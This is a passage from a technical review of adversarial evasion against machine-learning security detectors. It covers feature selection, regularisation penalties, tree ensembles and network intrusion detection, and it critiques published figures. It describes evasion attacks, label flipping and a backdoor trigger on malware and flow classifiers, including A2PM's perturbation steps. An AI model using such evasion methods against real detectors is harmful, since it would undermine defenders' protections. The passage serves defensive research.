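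The weak features slightly raise the score of every malicious item. A sparse attacker has to cancel this increase but gains no new feature worth changing. A dense attacker can move twelve more features without increasing the attack distance, and moving them lowers the score by more than their presence raised it. When all weights are positive, the dense distance in this set-up is exactly half the weighted average gap, so adding a feature lowers it whenever that feature's gap is below the current average. Adding a useful feature raises the sparse distance as long as its weight does not exceed the largest existing weight.

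Features have limited ranges, so changing a single feature by 2.3 is often impossible. If no feature can move by more than 1.1, the sparse attacker has to change three features to evade the full detector but only two to evade the reduced one, so the conclusion is the same.

The infinity-norm case also roughly explains McCarthy and colleagues' result, since the fast gradient sign method moves every feature by the same step ε. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* that such an attack lowers a linear classifier's score by ε × ‖w‖₁, so every feature with a nonzero weight adds to the damage. On images of handwritten 3s and 7s, the attack cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to zero. When they filtered each image by rewriting it as a sum of simple patterns and keeping only about the strongest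 2%, the attack reduced accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, even when the attacker knew about the filter. Unlike ordinary feature selection, the filter chooses different patterns for each image, but it limits the dense attacker in a similar way.

The worked example keeps the weights fixed when features are removed. In practice the designer retrains the detector, and the retrained detector may put more weight on the remaining features. Attack distances are also hard to compare between detectors with different numbers of features, so some researchers normalise the distance by dividing it by a factor that grows with the number of features.

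### Penalties that prepare for an attack

A designer can also influence the norm of the weights directly, through regularisation, which means adding a penalty on large weights to the training objective. A support vector machine (SVM) with a general penalty picks w and b to

minimise c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training item and −1 for a benign one. The second term, the hinge loss, charges for every item that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The constant c sets how strict the penalty is.

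Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that this problem is equivalent to one that has no penalty but lets an opponent disturb the training data in the worst possible way. The opponent has a total budget of c across all items, measured in the dual of the norm in the penalty. Moving an item raises its loss by at most the distance moved times ‖w‖, so the opponent can add at most c‖w‖. If no straight boundary separates the classes, at least one item always lies on the wrong side, and the opponent can add exactly c‖w‖ by using the whole budget on it.

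The right penalty on the weights depends on the attacker. The designer should penalise the infinity-norm of the weights against a sparse attacker, whose changes are measured by the 1-norm, and the 1-norm of the weights against an infinity-norm attacker. The standard SVM is already the right choice against a 2-norm attacker.

An infinity-norm penalty depends only on the largest weight, so the other weights can grow to that size without increasing the penalty, and the weights tend to become equal. If all 16 weights in the invented detector are set to 1, a typical malicious item scores 3.2. The smallest sparse change rises from 2.3 to 3.2, while the smallest dense change falls from 0.33 to 0.2. Whether this detector still works well on unaltered data depends on how noisy the weak features are.

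A 1-norm penalty, by contrast, sets many weights to exactly zero, because it is the Lasso's constraint in another form. By the same reasoning, this popular kind of feature selection suits dense attacks but is a poor match for sparse ones.

For evasion, the recipe is only a guide, because Xu and colleagues' opponent disturbs training items of both classes under one shared budget, whereas real attackers alter only malicious items, each with its own budget, after training. Two other results cover some of this difference. When a linear boundary separates the classes, the classifier whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training item is the one with the smallest weights in the dual norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) takes this lemma from earlier work.

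In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculated the errors of linear classifiers on idealised, normally distributed data, giving every training item its own budget. Against infinity-norm attacks, the 1-norm penalty beat the 2-norm penalty when training data were scarce and the attacks were large. As the attacks grew, the best penalty moved smoothly from the 2-norm to the 1-norm. Network detectors usually have thousands of training flows for every feature, so the choice of penalty may matter less for them than for a spam filter with a large vocabulary and few labelled emails.

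### Testing the penalties on spam and PDF files

In Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, the researchers tried to get some of the benefits of both penalties with a combination they call octagonal:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1

With two weights, the region that the penalty allows is an octagon. It has corners on the axes, where one weight is zero, and on the diagonals, where the two weights have equal size. Raising ρ makes the weights more even but sets fewer of them to zero.

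They measured both properties. Sparsity S is the share of weights that equal zero. Weight evenness is

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d × ‖w‖∞)

which is 1 when all d weights have the same size and 1/d when only one weight is not zero. The invented 16-feature detector has S = 0 and E = 7/16 = 0.44. Setting its twelve weak weights to zero gives S = 0.75 and E = 0.25. The result depends on whether the dropped features still count towards d. Over the four remaining features alone E is 1, the highest possible value, even though the sparse attacker's job has become easier.

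Demontis and colleagues compared SVMs with five different penalties: the 2-norm, the infinity-norm, the 1-norm, the octagonal norm, and the elastic net, which mixes the 1-norm with the squared 2-norm. The spam filter used the 200 most informative words, and the attacker could add or remove any of them. The PDF malware detector used counts of 114 keywords that describe the objects inside a file. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing one can break the file. For each task, the researchers drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious items at random, trained on half and tested on the other half, and repeated this five times. The simulated attacker knew the detector completely.

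In both tasks, the infinity-norm SVM lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features, as the formula predicts. Changing one word lowers the score by at most the largest weight, and the infinity-norm penalty keeps that weight small. The octagonal SVM was reasonably secure with far fewer nonzero weights, which makes a detector faster and easier to interpret. In a demonstration on an image of a handwritten 9, the infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs held up better against a sparse attack, while the standard and elastic-net SVMs held up better against a 2-norm attack.

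These tests support the pairing of penalties and attackers, but the tests are small. The researchers also tuned each SVM to maximise a sum of clean performance, E and S, so the tuning rewarded even and sparse weights. They did not vary the initial choice of 200 words or 114 keywords.

E was misleading on the PDF data, where the octagonal SVM was more secure than the standard SVM despite having less even weights. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the restriction on the attacker, who can only add keywords. This attacker lowers the score by adding keywords with negative weights, so the smallest sparse change is the score divided by the absolute value of the most negative weight. E also counts how evenly the positive weights are spread, which doesn't affect this attacker.

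### Does weight evenness predict hardness of evasion?

Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how even a linear classifier's weights are and how hard the classifier is to evade. They tested 200 linear classifiers, each trained on 200 different samples. Earlier work on spam filters had recommended even weights because they force the attacker to change more words. Zhang and colleagues wanted to use evenness in their feature selection method to estimate hardness of evasion quickly, without simulating attacks.

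They used another definition of evenness, which sorts the weights by size, from largest to smallest, and tracks how quickly their running total approaches the full sum:

E = 2/(d − 1) × [d − Σₖ (sum of the k largest weights ÷ sum of all weights)]

with signs ignored and k running from 1 to d. This measure also reaches 1 for equal weights, but falls to 0 when a single weight does all the work. For the invented 16-feature detector it is 0.66, compared with 0.44 on the other definition. The two agree on the extremes, so the choice of formula probably does not explain the missing correlation.

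Zhang and colleagues suggest that evenness fails because it depends only on the weights and not on how the data are distributed. The dual-norm formula supports this. The sparse distance is g(x)/‖w‖∞ and the infinity-norm distance is g(x)/‖w‖₁. Demontis and colleagues' E is the first divided by the second, divided again by d, so the score g(x) cancels out. E therefore measures how much harder a sparse attack is than a dense one, but not how far either attacker has to go. Two detectors with four weights of 1 each are both perfectly even, but if the class averages differ by 1 on each feature in the first and by 0.5 in the second, the smallest sparse changes are 2 and 1.

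The data also limit how robust a linear classifier can be, whatever its weights. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that when the averages of two classes are close together, small changes can easily fool any linear classifier with a low error rate.

The correlation may also be low because, if the 200 classifiers differed only in their training samples, their evenness may have varied too little to produce a strong one. Demontis and colleagues changed the penalty while keeping the data the same, which shifts evenness much more, so their results are compatible with the near-zero correlation. Evenness can help a designer choose between penalties for one set of features when the attack is sparse, but it is a poor way to compare detectors whose features or data differ, as feature selection requires.

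### Tree ensembles

The formula holds approximately for some nonlinear detectors. Franceschi and colleagues extended their analysis to classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the data, as seems to be the case for many neural networks. For these classifiers, the gradient of the score at the nearest point of the boundary replaces w. This gradient measures how strongly each feature affects the score.

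Tree ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost don't fit this description. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) describes them as the strongest and most widely used option for flow features. Each tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the longest gap is above 3 seconds, so the score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. These models have no weights to take a norm of, and their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

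Suppose a detector has three one-question trees that vote by majority. Each tree flags an item if its own feature is above a threshold, and the thresholds are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.88. A malicious item has the value 0.9 for all three features, so the attacker can win two votes by lowering the second feature by 0.3 and the third by 0.02. If the designer drops the first feature and the retrained replacement tree splits on the third feature at 0.85, the attacker can win two votes by lowering the third feature alone by 0.05. This helps both the sparse attacker, who changes one feature instead of two, and the dense attacker, who makes a smaller overall change. A different retrained threshold could have made evasion harder for both. The effect of dropping a feature depends on how the questions are spread over the features and how close the thresholds are to malicious items.

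Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) that finding an item that evades a tree ensemble is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They still found the smallest evading changes for practical models, using an optimisation program that searches over combinations of thresholds. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses this exact search as its strongest attack.

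Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The two tree ensembles had error rates of 0.20% and 0.25%, among the lowest, but were the easiest to evade by every measure of how much an image was changed. Among the linear models, the one with a 1-norm penalty was much easier to evade than the one with a 2-norm penalty, although both had an error rate of 1.5%. The researchers attribute this to the 1-norm model's large weights on a few pixels, which would be expected to make it vulnerable to sparse attacks.

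They then retrained the boosted trees on images in which an attacker had altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels. Evading the new model required altering more pixels than evading any other model, but it took smaller changes than evading the original when measured by the 1-norm, 2-norm or infinity-norm. So with trees too, a defence against one type of attacker can make evasion easier for another, though no simple formula predicts by how much.

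Tree models are not always this fragile. On a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, Zaro let an attacker change 42 of 82 flow features, by up to about a factor of two for a typical feature. Under a search designed for trees, a random forest and XGBoost each still caught 99.7% of the altered attack flows, and an exact search like Kantchelian and colleagues' confirmed their robustness. A convolutional neural network caught 90.9% in its worst case. The digit attacker could alter any pixel, but Zaro's could not change the server's replies or the TCP flags, which may explain much of the difference between the digit and traffic results.

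## What do experiments find when a detector uses fewer features?

Experiments disagree on whether detectors that use fewer features are easier to evade, largely because researchers measure the attacker's work differently. Some measure the total change an attacker must make to an item, while others divide that total by a factor that grows with the number of features. The same reduction in features can therefore make a detector look weaker by the first measure and stronger by the second.

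### Counting the total change

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, trained eight spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000 to arrive. Four were SVMs and four used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. In each group, one filter used the 1,000 words with the highest information gain, and the others used the top 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000. The simulated spammer could add or disguise a limited number of words per message, starting with those that had the largest weights.

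On unaltered mail the eight filters performed about equally well, which gave no reason to prefer a large vocabulary. Under attack, the logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the other seven however many words the spammer changed, but 30 to 50 changes per message were enough to get all the spam past any of the filters. Vocabulary size can't fully explain its advantage, because it also beat the SVM with 20,000 words.

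Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) got a similar result in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, which tested feature reduction as a defence for a neural network that detects malicious Android apps. Their data covered 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious, with 545,333 yes-or-no features such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker could add up to 20 features to an app, all in its manifest, the file that declares the app's components and permissions. New entries there do not interfere with how the app works.

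With all features in use, the attack disguised about 62% of the malware that the network had previously caught. When the researchers kept only the features with the highest mutual information, up to about 1,600 of them, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed about 12.5 additions on average instead of 15. At around 1,700 features the success rate returned to about 60%, but it varied a lot between feature sets of similar size. The researchers concluded they could not recommend feature reduction as a defence.

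Their worst result came when they kept only the features found in the manifest, and the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time. This had little to do with the number of features, since 233,727 remained. The cut removed the features the attacker could not change and kept the ones the attacker could.

Like Li and Vorobeychik, Zhang and colleagues warn that feature selection can make a filter easier to evade. But they point out that hardness of evasion may depend on the number of features because it is an average distance, and they rescale it when they use it to select features.

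### Dividing by the number of features

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, argue that comparing total changes is unfair to small feature sets, because the same change is a larger share of what a small detector reads. They take the smallest change δ that makes the detector misclassify an item and divide its size by a factor that depends on f, the number of features in use:

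normalised attack distance = ‖δ‖_p / f^(1/p)

If every feature runs from 0 to 1, no change can be larger than f^(1/p), so the normalised distance is the fraction of the largest possible change that the attacker needed to make. Under the 1-norm, it is the average change per feature, including unchanged features. Under the 2-norm, it is the root-mean-square change. Under the infinity-norm, the factor is 1, so the distance does not change. For example, if an attacker changes two of ten features by 0.3 and 0.4, the normalised distances under these three norms are 0.07, 0.16 and 0.4.

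The researchers expect feature selection to help because it reduces overfitting. They illustrate this with a made-up dataset of 20 points and two features, only one of which differs between the classes. An SVM trained on both features tilts its boundary to fit the noise in the useless one. An attacker can then place an item between the learned boundary and the ideal one, where the SVM misclassifies it.

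Their experiments used logistic regression on three tasks. The first was telling handwritten 7s from 9s in 14,251 images of 784 pixels each. The second was telling ransomware from harmless software, using 1,770 programs described by how often they made each of 232 system calls. The third was telling malicious PDF files from harmless ones, using 11,944 files described by how often each of 114 keywords appeared. A Lasso-style penalty selected the features. Because the training software left small weights instead of exact zeros, the researchers set weights below a threshold to zero. The threshold was 0.01 for the digits and ransomware and 0.1 for the PDF files.

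They trained on nine-tenths of the data and attacked items from the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been used for the attacks. The simulated attacker knew the model and searched for the smallest change that would reverse its classification. The published algorithm lets this attacker lower a keyword count, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow only additions to PDF files.

On the digits, cutting the features from 784 to 10 had these effects:

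| Norm | Total change needed | Normalised distance, as reported | Normalised distance, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm (sparse) | falls to about a third | 4 times higher | 26 times higher |
| 2-norm | stable, except for a drop at 10 features | 7 times higher | at most 9 times higher |
| Infinity-norm (dense) | 10 times higher | 10 times higher | 10 times higher |

The total changes follow the pattern expected from the dual norms. The study states in one sentence that the infinity-norm distance falls as features are dropped, but this must be an error, because normalisation does not change that distance and the normalised value rose tenfold.

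The reported 1-norm figures, a total change that falls to a third and a normalised distance that rises fourfold, are inconsistent. Cutting the features from 784 to 10 makes the divisor 78.4 times smaller, so if the total change falls to a third, the normalised distance should rise about 26 times (78.4 / 3). A fourfold rise would require the total change to fall to about a twentieth. Whichever figure is wrong, the total change fell and the normalised distance rose, but the size of the result is unclear.

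### Security score and lost accuracy

A defender doesn't know in advance which norm describes the attacker, so Bao and colleagues average the three normalised distances into one security score. (The printed formula divides by f^(1/p) a second time, which is probably another slip, as the text describes a plain average of normalised distances.) They then compare the score with the accuracy lost:

| Data | Features kept | Security score | Loss of accuracy |
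|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 of 784 | 2 times higher | about 1.5% |
| Digits | 10 of 784 | 5 times higher | about 4.5% |
| Ransomware | 50 of 232 | 2 times higher | very small |
| Ransomware | 10 of 232 | 3.5 times higher | about 6% |
| PDF malware | 10 of 114 | 1.7 times higher | 0.3% |

The last score is an interpretation, since the study describes the gain on PDF files as "0.7 times". The fivefold rise on the digits is too low. If the three distances rose 4, 7 and 10 times, their average should have risen at least 7 times, because the infinity-norm distance counts most in the score. That distance is the largest change to any feature, which is never smaller than the root-mean-square change, which is never smaller than the average change per feature.

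The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. A PDF detector that uses ten keywords is almost as accurate as one that uses 114, but the loss on ransomware is 6%, which is much more serious. If that means six percentage points and the extra errors fall evenly on both classes, the detector wrongly flags six more of every 100 harmless programs. The study compares accuracy without holding the false positive rate fixed, so it does not show how many alarms a security team would have to deal with.

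### Are altered items easier to spot?

To support their normalisation, Bao and colleagues also measured how much altered items differ from ordinary ones. If the difference grows as features are removed, a defender could catch more attacks by looking for unusual items. They used a version of the maximum mean discrepancy that scales each row of features to add up to 1, then takes the squared distance between the average rows of the two groups.

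On the digits, for every number of features, the discrepancy between altered items and clean training items was 10 to 100 times the discrepancy between clean training items and clean test items. With fewer features, both discrepancies grew at roughly the same exponential rate, so the gap between them widened. The researchers conclude that attacks become exponentially easier to detect.

The widening gap does not support that conclusion, because a defender has to tell attacks apart from ordinary variation, which grew just as fast. Suppose the discrepancy grows from 1 to 50 for clean items and from 20 to 1,000 for altered ones. The gap grows from 19 to 950, but the discrepancy for altered items is still 20 times that for clean items.

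Some of the growth probably comes from the scaling alone. If a row has f equal values that add up to 1, each value is 1/f and the sum of their squares is also 1/f. Going from 784 features to 10 therefore makes such squared quantities about 78 times larger, even without an attack. The measurement shows that altered items differ from clean ones as a group, but comparing groups helps little against an intruder who sends a single altered file.

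### Whom the normalised distance suits

Bao and colleagues took their scaling factor from research on images. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) wanted to compare attacks on images of different sizes. For a given change per pixel, the p-norm of the whole change grows like d^(1/p), where d is the number of pixels. They therefore increased the attack's budget at the same rate, so that it could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception.

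That makes sense for pictures, where the attacker doesn't want a person looking at the image to notice the change. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same images to several resolutions and found that attacks became easier as resolution increased. They measure the size of an attack by its mean square error, the square of the normalised 2-norm distance. A per-pixel measure is a fair way to compare the versions because each shows the same scene and the viewer sees all of it.

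Spammers have different constraints. Suppose a spammer must change 20 words to get past a filter that reads 1,000 words, but only 10 to get past one that reads 100. The normalised distance rises from 0.02 to 0.1, which makes the smaller filter look five times as secure, although the spammer has half as much work. The same happens with the invented 16-feature detector from the previous section. When the designer keeps only its four strong features, the smallest sparse change falls from 2.3 to 2.0, while its normalised value rises from 0.14 to 0.5.

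The normalised distance can rise even when the detector's behaviour stays the same. A linear detector might have 1,000 features, 900 of them with a weight of zero. Deleting those 900 changes no verdict and makes no attack harder or easier, but it multiplies the normalised 1-norm distance by ten and the normalised 2-norm distance by about three. Bao and colleagues come close to this case when they set very small weights to zero.

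The normalised distance is therefore a measure of security only if the defender also looks for unusual items, and judges them by their average change over the selected features. Even this defender has no clear reason to give the classifier fewer features, because they could monitor a few features for unusual values while the classifier uses all of them.

The 2-norm factor may also be too large. Suppose the defender adds up the squared deviations of f independent features, each measured in standard deviations. The natural spread of that sum grows like √f, while a change of size d adds d² to the sum. So d must grow like f^(1/4) for the change to stay equally conspicuous. Going from 784 features to 10 would then justify a correction factor of 3, whereas the normalisation applies a factor of 9.

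Counting total changes assumes that each change takes the attacker effort, and that this effort doesn't depend on how many other features the detector reads. This fits spam and malicious PDF files well. Demontis and colleagues argue that only sparse attacks make sense in these cases, because the attacker wants to modify as few features as possible.

Counting changed features works less well for network flows, where one action can change many at once. An intruder who waits longer between two packets changes the flow's duration, longest gap, mean gap and number of packets per second. Evading a detector that uses all four features counts as four changes, compared with one change for a detector that uses only one of them, but the intruder does the same thing in both cases. Counts can therefore exaggerate the security of large feature sets with many near-duplicates.

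The two measures agree for the dense infinity-norm attacker because normalisation does not affect infinity-norm distance. The study's most reliable finding is therefore that dense attacks on the digits became harder with fewer features.

Another objection is that an attacker could use the features that the designer removed. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the attacker to gain little if the original feature set was reasonable. Li and Vorobeychik's work on substitution gives a reason to doubt that, at least for text. Bao and colleagues also suggest that malware detectors could drop only the features that indicate harmless behaviour, so that the attacker has fewer ways to make a malicious file look benign, but they leave testing this to future work.

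### Ordinary reduction methods under three attacks

Meymani and Razavi-Far compared more methods and classifiers, though their attacks are less like evasion. They tested mutual information, permutation importance, recursive feature elimination and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces the features with fewer weighted combinations of them, so it is not strictly feature selection, because the detector still needs all the original measurements.

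Their dataset contains more than 11,000 files, and they kept a fifth of them for testing. It comes from research on advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, well-funded groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. Laurenza, Lazzeretti and Mazzotti (2018), in *Malware triage for early identification of Advanced Persistent Threat activities*, say this line of work aims to find files that seem related to known groups, so that analysts can examine them first. They state that this step does not aim to detect APT malware. A mistake in the 16-class task therefore does not necessarily mean that a malicious file was classified as harmless.

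The first of the three attacks flipped 5% or 15% of the training labels, choosing among files close to an SVM's decision boundary. The backdoor attack added 0.01 to every second feature in 20% of the training files and gave those files a label of the attacker's choice, then added the same trigger to all the test files. The third attack, a universal perturbation, changed only the test files. It added one number to every feature of every test file, using the most damaging of 1,000 evenly spaced values within ±0.25 in a weak version and ±0.5 in a strong one. The researchers had standardised the features, so 0.25 is a quarter of a standard deviation.

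Adding the same number to every feature is an unusual dense attack, because the attacker cannot raise some features and lower others. If a linear detector's score is 3x₁ − 3x₂, adding 0.25 to both features leaves the score unchanged, while lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by 0.25 reduces it by 1.5. If the designer removes x₂, adding 0.25 to x₁ raises the score by 0.75. Under this attack, feature selection can appear to help or hurt only because it changes how the weights cancel out.

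The researchers measure the effect of reduction with a mitigation score:

mitigation score = (clean − attacked, before reduction) − (clean − attacked, after reduction)

where "clean" and "attacked" stand for accuracy or macro-F1 on unaltered data and under attack. A positive score means that the attack causes a smaller drop after reduction. Suppose that accuracy falls from 95% to 70% before reduction and from 80% to 60% after it. The drops are 25 and 20 points, so the score is +5, although the reduced detector is 15 points worse on clean data and 10 points worse under attack.

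Rearranging the formula shows that the score equals the accuracy gained under attack plus the accuracy lost on clean data, so a detector can score higher by getting worse on clean data. The score can also be negative when a detector improves on both. If using fewer features raises accuracy from 80% to 95% on clean data and from 60% to 72% under attack, the score is −3. The researchers note that the score measures relative robustness, not absolute performance. A designer choosing between detectors needs the accuracy under attack itself.

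With that caveat, these were the results for accuracy, followed by the cases in which the score was negative on either measure:

| Classifier | Flipped labels and backdoor | Universal perturbation | Where reduction hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | gains with all four methods | gains with all four, largest for permutation importance | PCA, very slightly, on macro-F1 |
| Decision tree | marginal, mostly positive | gains except with recursive elimination | recursive elimination; PCA on macro-F1 |
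| Random forest | steady gains only with permutation importance | mixed | mutual information except under the strong perturbation; recursive elimination in most settings; PCA under perturbation |
| Neural network | moderate gains with all four | substantial gains with all four | recursive elimination on macro-F1, strong perturbation |
| k-nearest neighbours | marginal | gains with mutual information at both strengths | PCA, by a lot; recursive elimination under the weak perturbation; on macro-F1, every method but mutual information |

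Permutation importance and mutual information did best overall, but permutation importance hurt random forests and k-nearest neighbours under the weak perturbation. The results also depended on the measure used. Under the strong perturbation, recursive elimination improved the neural network's score for accuracy but worsened its score for macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

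Designers can learn less from the poisoning results than the number of positive scores suggests. The gains were close to zero for decision trees and k-nearest neighbours. The researchers also fitted the selection methods on the training data, so flipped labels could influence both the choice of features and the classifier, and the score does not separate the two effects. Random forests had some of the least consistent results. Mutual information, one of the two best methods overall, increased the damage to them in every setting except the strong perturbation.

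## How well do selected features hold up in network intrusion detection?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers varied how many features a detector used, but Vitorino and colleagues kept the number almost constant and varied which features it used, on four datasets of network flows. A feature set chosen separately for each dataset usually held up better than a general set of time features. Even with the better set, though, detectors performed much worse under attack unless they had also trained on altered flows.

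### Five rankings and a 1% threshold

Vitorino and colleagues scored the 83 initial features of each dataset with five methods. One was information gain. Another was recursive feature elimination, which removed one feature per round until one was left. The third, the chi-squared test, measures how strongly a feature depends on the class, compared with what chance would produce. The fourth, the mean absolute deviation, is the average distance of a feature's values from their mean. The fifth, the dispersion ratio, divides the arithmetic mean of the values by their geometric mean, so it is 1 if all values are equal and increases as they spread out. The last two methods ignore the labels, so they give high scores to any feature that varies a lot, whether or not it helps to find attacks.

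To combine the methods, the researchers rescaled each one's scores to add up to 100%, dropped features that scored below 1%, and ranked the rest by their average score. An equal share among 83 features would be 1.2%, so the threshold removes features that score only slightly below average.

They compared the selected sets with the same 24 time-related features on every dataset. These are statistics of the gaps between packets (for the whole flow, the client and the server), the flow's active and idle periods, and the rate of bulk transfers in each direction. The list comes from *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, Silva and colleagues, 2024), which based it on another group's importance rankings for the HIKARI data. Both the selected sets and the time-related set therefore come from ordinary, accuracy-based selection. The main difference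 is that the researchers chose the selected sets on each dataset and took the time-related set from elsewhere.

The two sets also overlap heavily:

| Dataset | Benign flows | Malicious flows | Features selected | Of these, in the time set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 872,105 | 266,507 | 26 | 18 |
| NewCICIDS (corrected CICIDS2017) | 638,432 | 106,538 | 26 | 17 |
| HIKARI21 | 517,582 | 37,696 | 22 | 18 |
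| NewHIKARI (later version of HIKARI21) | 214,904 | 13,349 | 22 | 15 |

On CICIDS2017, the selected set omits the four active-time features and the two bulk rates, and adds flow duration, connection flags, forward header size, destination port, bytes per second, and three measures of packet size. On HIKARI21, it adds only the connection flags and three totals of time features that the general set already includes in other forms.

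The count of 106,538 malicious flows in NewCICIDS is probably wrong. The reported accuracies imply that 36% of the test flows were malicious, but the counts give 14%. The two percentages agree if 106,538 covers only the malicious flows in the test set, which was 30% of the data.

### How the simulated attacker alters a flow

The altered flows come from the Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM), which Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) introduced in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*. The attacker knows which features the detector uses and can see its verdicts, but not its internal workings. A2PM is meant to keep the altered flows realistic. An older attack tested in the paper for comparison gave one flow two destination ports at once, which no real flow can have.

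For a numerical feature, A2PM records the smallest value m and the largest value M among flows of the same attack type. It then computes a change

P = (M − m) × ε, with ε drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.3

and adds or subtracts it, capping the result so that it stays between m and M. If the longest pause in one type of attack runs from 0 to 100 seconds, a single step moves it by 10 to 30 seconds. For categories, such as connection flags, A2PM swaps in a combination that already occurs in flows of that type. The user can lock some features. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers locked the port and the protocol.

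These steps can be large because a few extreme flows can widen the range. If the change is upwards, a flow whose longest pause is 1 second would jump to at least 11 seconds. Vitorino and colleagues repeated the changes until every malicious flow passed as benign or 15 rounds were complete. The limit was 50 rounds in the 2022 experiments.

A2PM keeps each numerical value within a plausible range but doesn't make the values consistent with one another. In one published example, it altered a flow from Slowloris, an attack that exhausts a web server by holding many connections open. The flow's duration rose from 109 to 119 seconds, the mean gap between packets rose from 13.6 to 19.4 seconds, and the rate fell from 0.0825 to 0.0429 packets per second. Over the flow's duration, the original rate and mean gap both imply nine packets, but the altered rate implies five and the altered mean gap implies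 seven.

Zaro measured how much such contradictions matter, using different attacks on a corrected CIC-IDS2017. Every unaltered test flow satisfied eight arithmetic identities, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration, but 74–93% of the altered flows broke at least one kind of identity involving a changed feature. When Zaro recomputed the dependent features after every step, the tree models' detection rates barely changed. Inconsistent rows may therefore have distorted Vitorino and colleagues' results less than expected, though nobody has repeated the check with A2PM.

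### F1 before and after the attack

Vitorino and colleagues trained four kinds of tree model: random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM (a faster relative of XGBoost) and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that an analyst can read them. Each trained on 70% of a dataset and faced an attack tailored to it on the other 30%. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, before and after the attack:

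| Data and feature set | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, time | 89.65 → 0.01 | 89.83 → 0.06 | 89.09 → 0.09 | 89.13 → 0.01 |
| CICIDS2017, selected | 97.55 → 61.46 | 97.58 → 14.65 | 97.46 → 48.68 | 97.19 → 21.43 |
| NewCICIDS, time | 99.87 → 0.01 | 99.92 → 0.01 | 99.71 → 0.06 | 99.80 → 0.22 |
| NewCICIDS, selected | 99.97 → 1.02 | 99.98 → 10.34 | 99.96 → 23.07 | 99.97 → 16.47 |
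| HIKARI21, time | 19.68 → 0.01 | 31.89 → 0.01 | 32.01 → 0.01 | 32.67 → 0.01 |
| HIKARI21, selected | 20.16 → 0.01 | 32.53 → 0.01 | 30.69 → 0.01 | 33.13 → 0.01 |
| NewHIKARI, time | 83.54 → 0.01 | 83.60 → 0.35 | 83.76 → 0.01 | 83.64 → 25.83 |
| NewHIKARI, selected | 84.93 → 10.41 | 84.80 → 67.78 | 84.99 → 66.09 | 84.74 → 57.14 |

The attack defeated almost every detector completely when the detectors used only time features. Detectors using the selected features did better on three of the four datasets, but the best result was an F1 of 68%, and XGBoost fell from 98% to 15% on CICIDS2017. No model was consistently the safest. The random forest held up best on CICIDS2017 but worst on NewCICIDS and NewHIKARI.

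On HIKARI21, the detectors caught at most a quarter of the malicious flows with either feature set, even before any attack altered them. Their accuracy was still around 93%, because 93% of the flows are benign. The similar scores for the two sets are unsurprising, since the selected set adds so little on this dataset.

Vitorino and colleagues misread precision as recall in one of their NewHIKARI results. They conclude that XGBoost with time features and EBM caught more than half of the altered flows, because their precision after the attack was 58.33% and 98.84%. The earlier benchmark draws the same conclusion. Recall, the share of attacks caught, was 0.17% for XGBoost and 14.86% for EBM. The test data held about 4,005 malicious flows, so the XGBoost figures are consistent with 12 alarms, 7 of them genuine, and about 3,998 missed attacks. The same problem applies on NewCICIDS, where they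 highlight EBM's 31% precision under attack as a sign of better robustness, although its recall was 0.11%.

### The effect of adversarial training

The researchers then repeated everything with adversarial training. For every malicious training flow, A2PM made a copy with a change to one feature, and the models trained on the originals and the copies together. These are the F1 scores of the retrained models, again before and after the attack:

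| Data and feature set | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, time | 84.96 → 84.84 | 87.27 → 86.28 | 85.97 → 84.03 | 86.60 → 74.48 |
| CICIDS2017, selected | 96.95 → 96.95 | 97.43 → 97.43 | 97.16 → 97.15 | 97.07 → 96.95 |
| NewCICIDS, time | 99.54 → 99.48 | 99.90 → 99.77 | 99.60 → 92.36 | 99.72 → 97.32 |
| NewCICIDS, selected | 99.96 → 95.48 | 99.96 → 99.62 | 99.95 → 99.71 | 99.97 → 99.50 |
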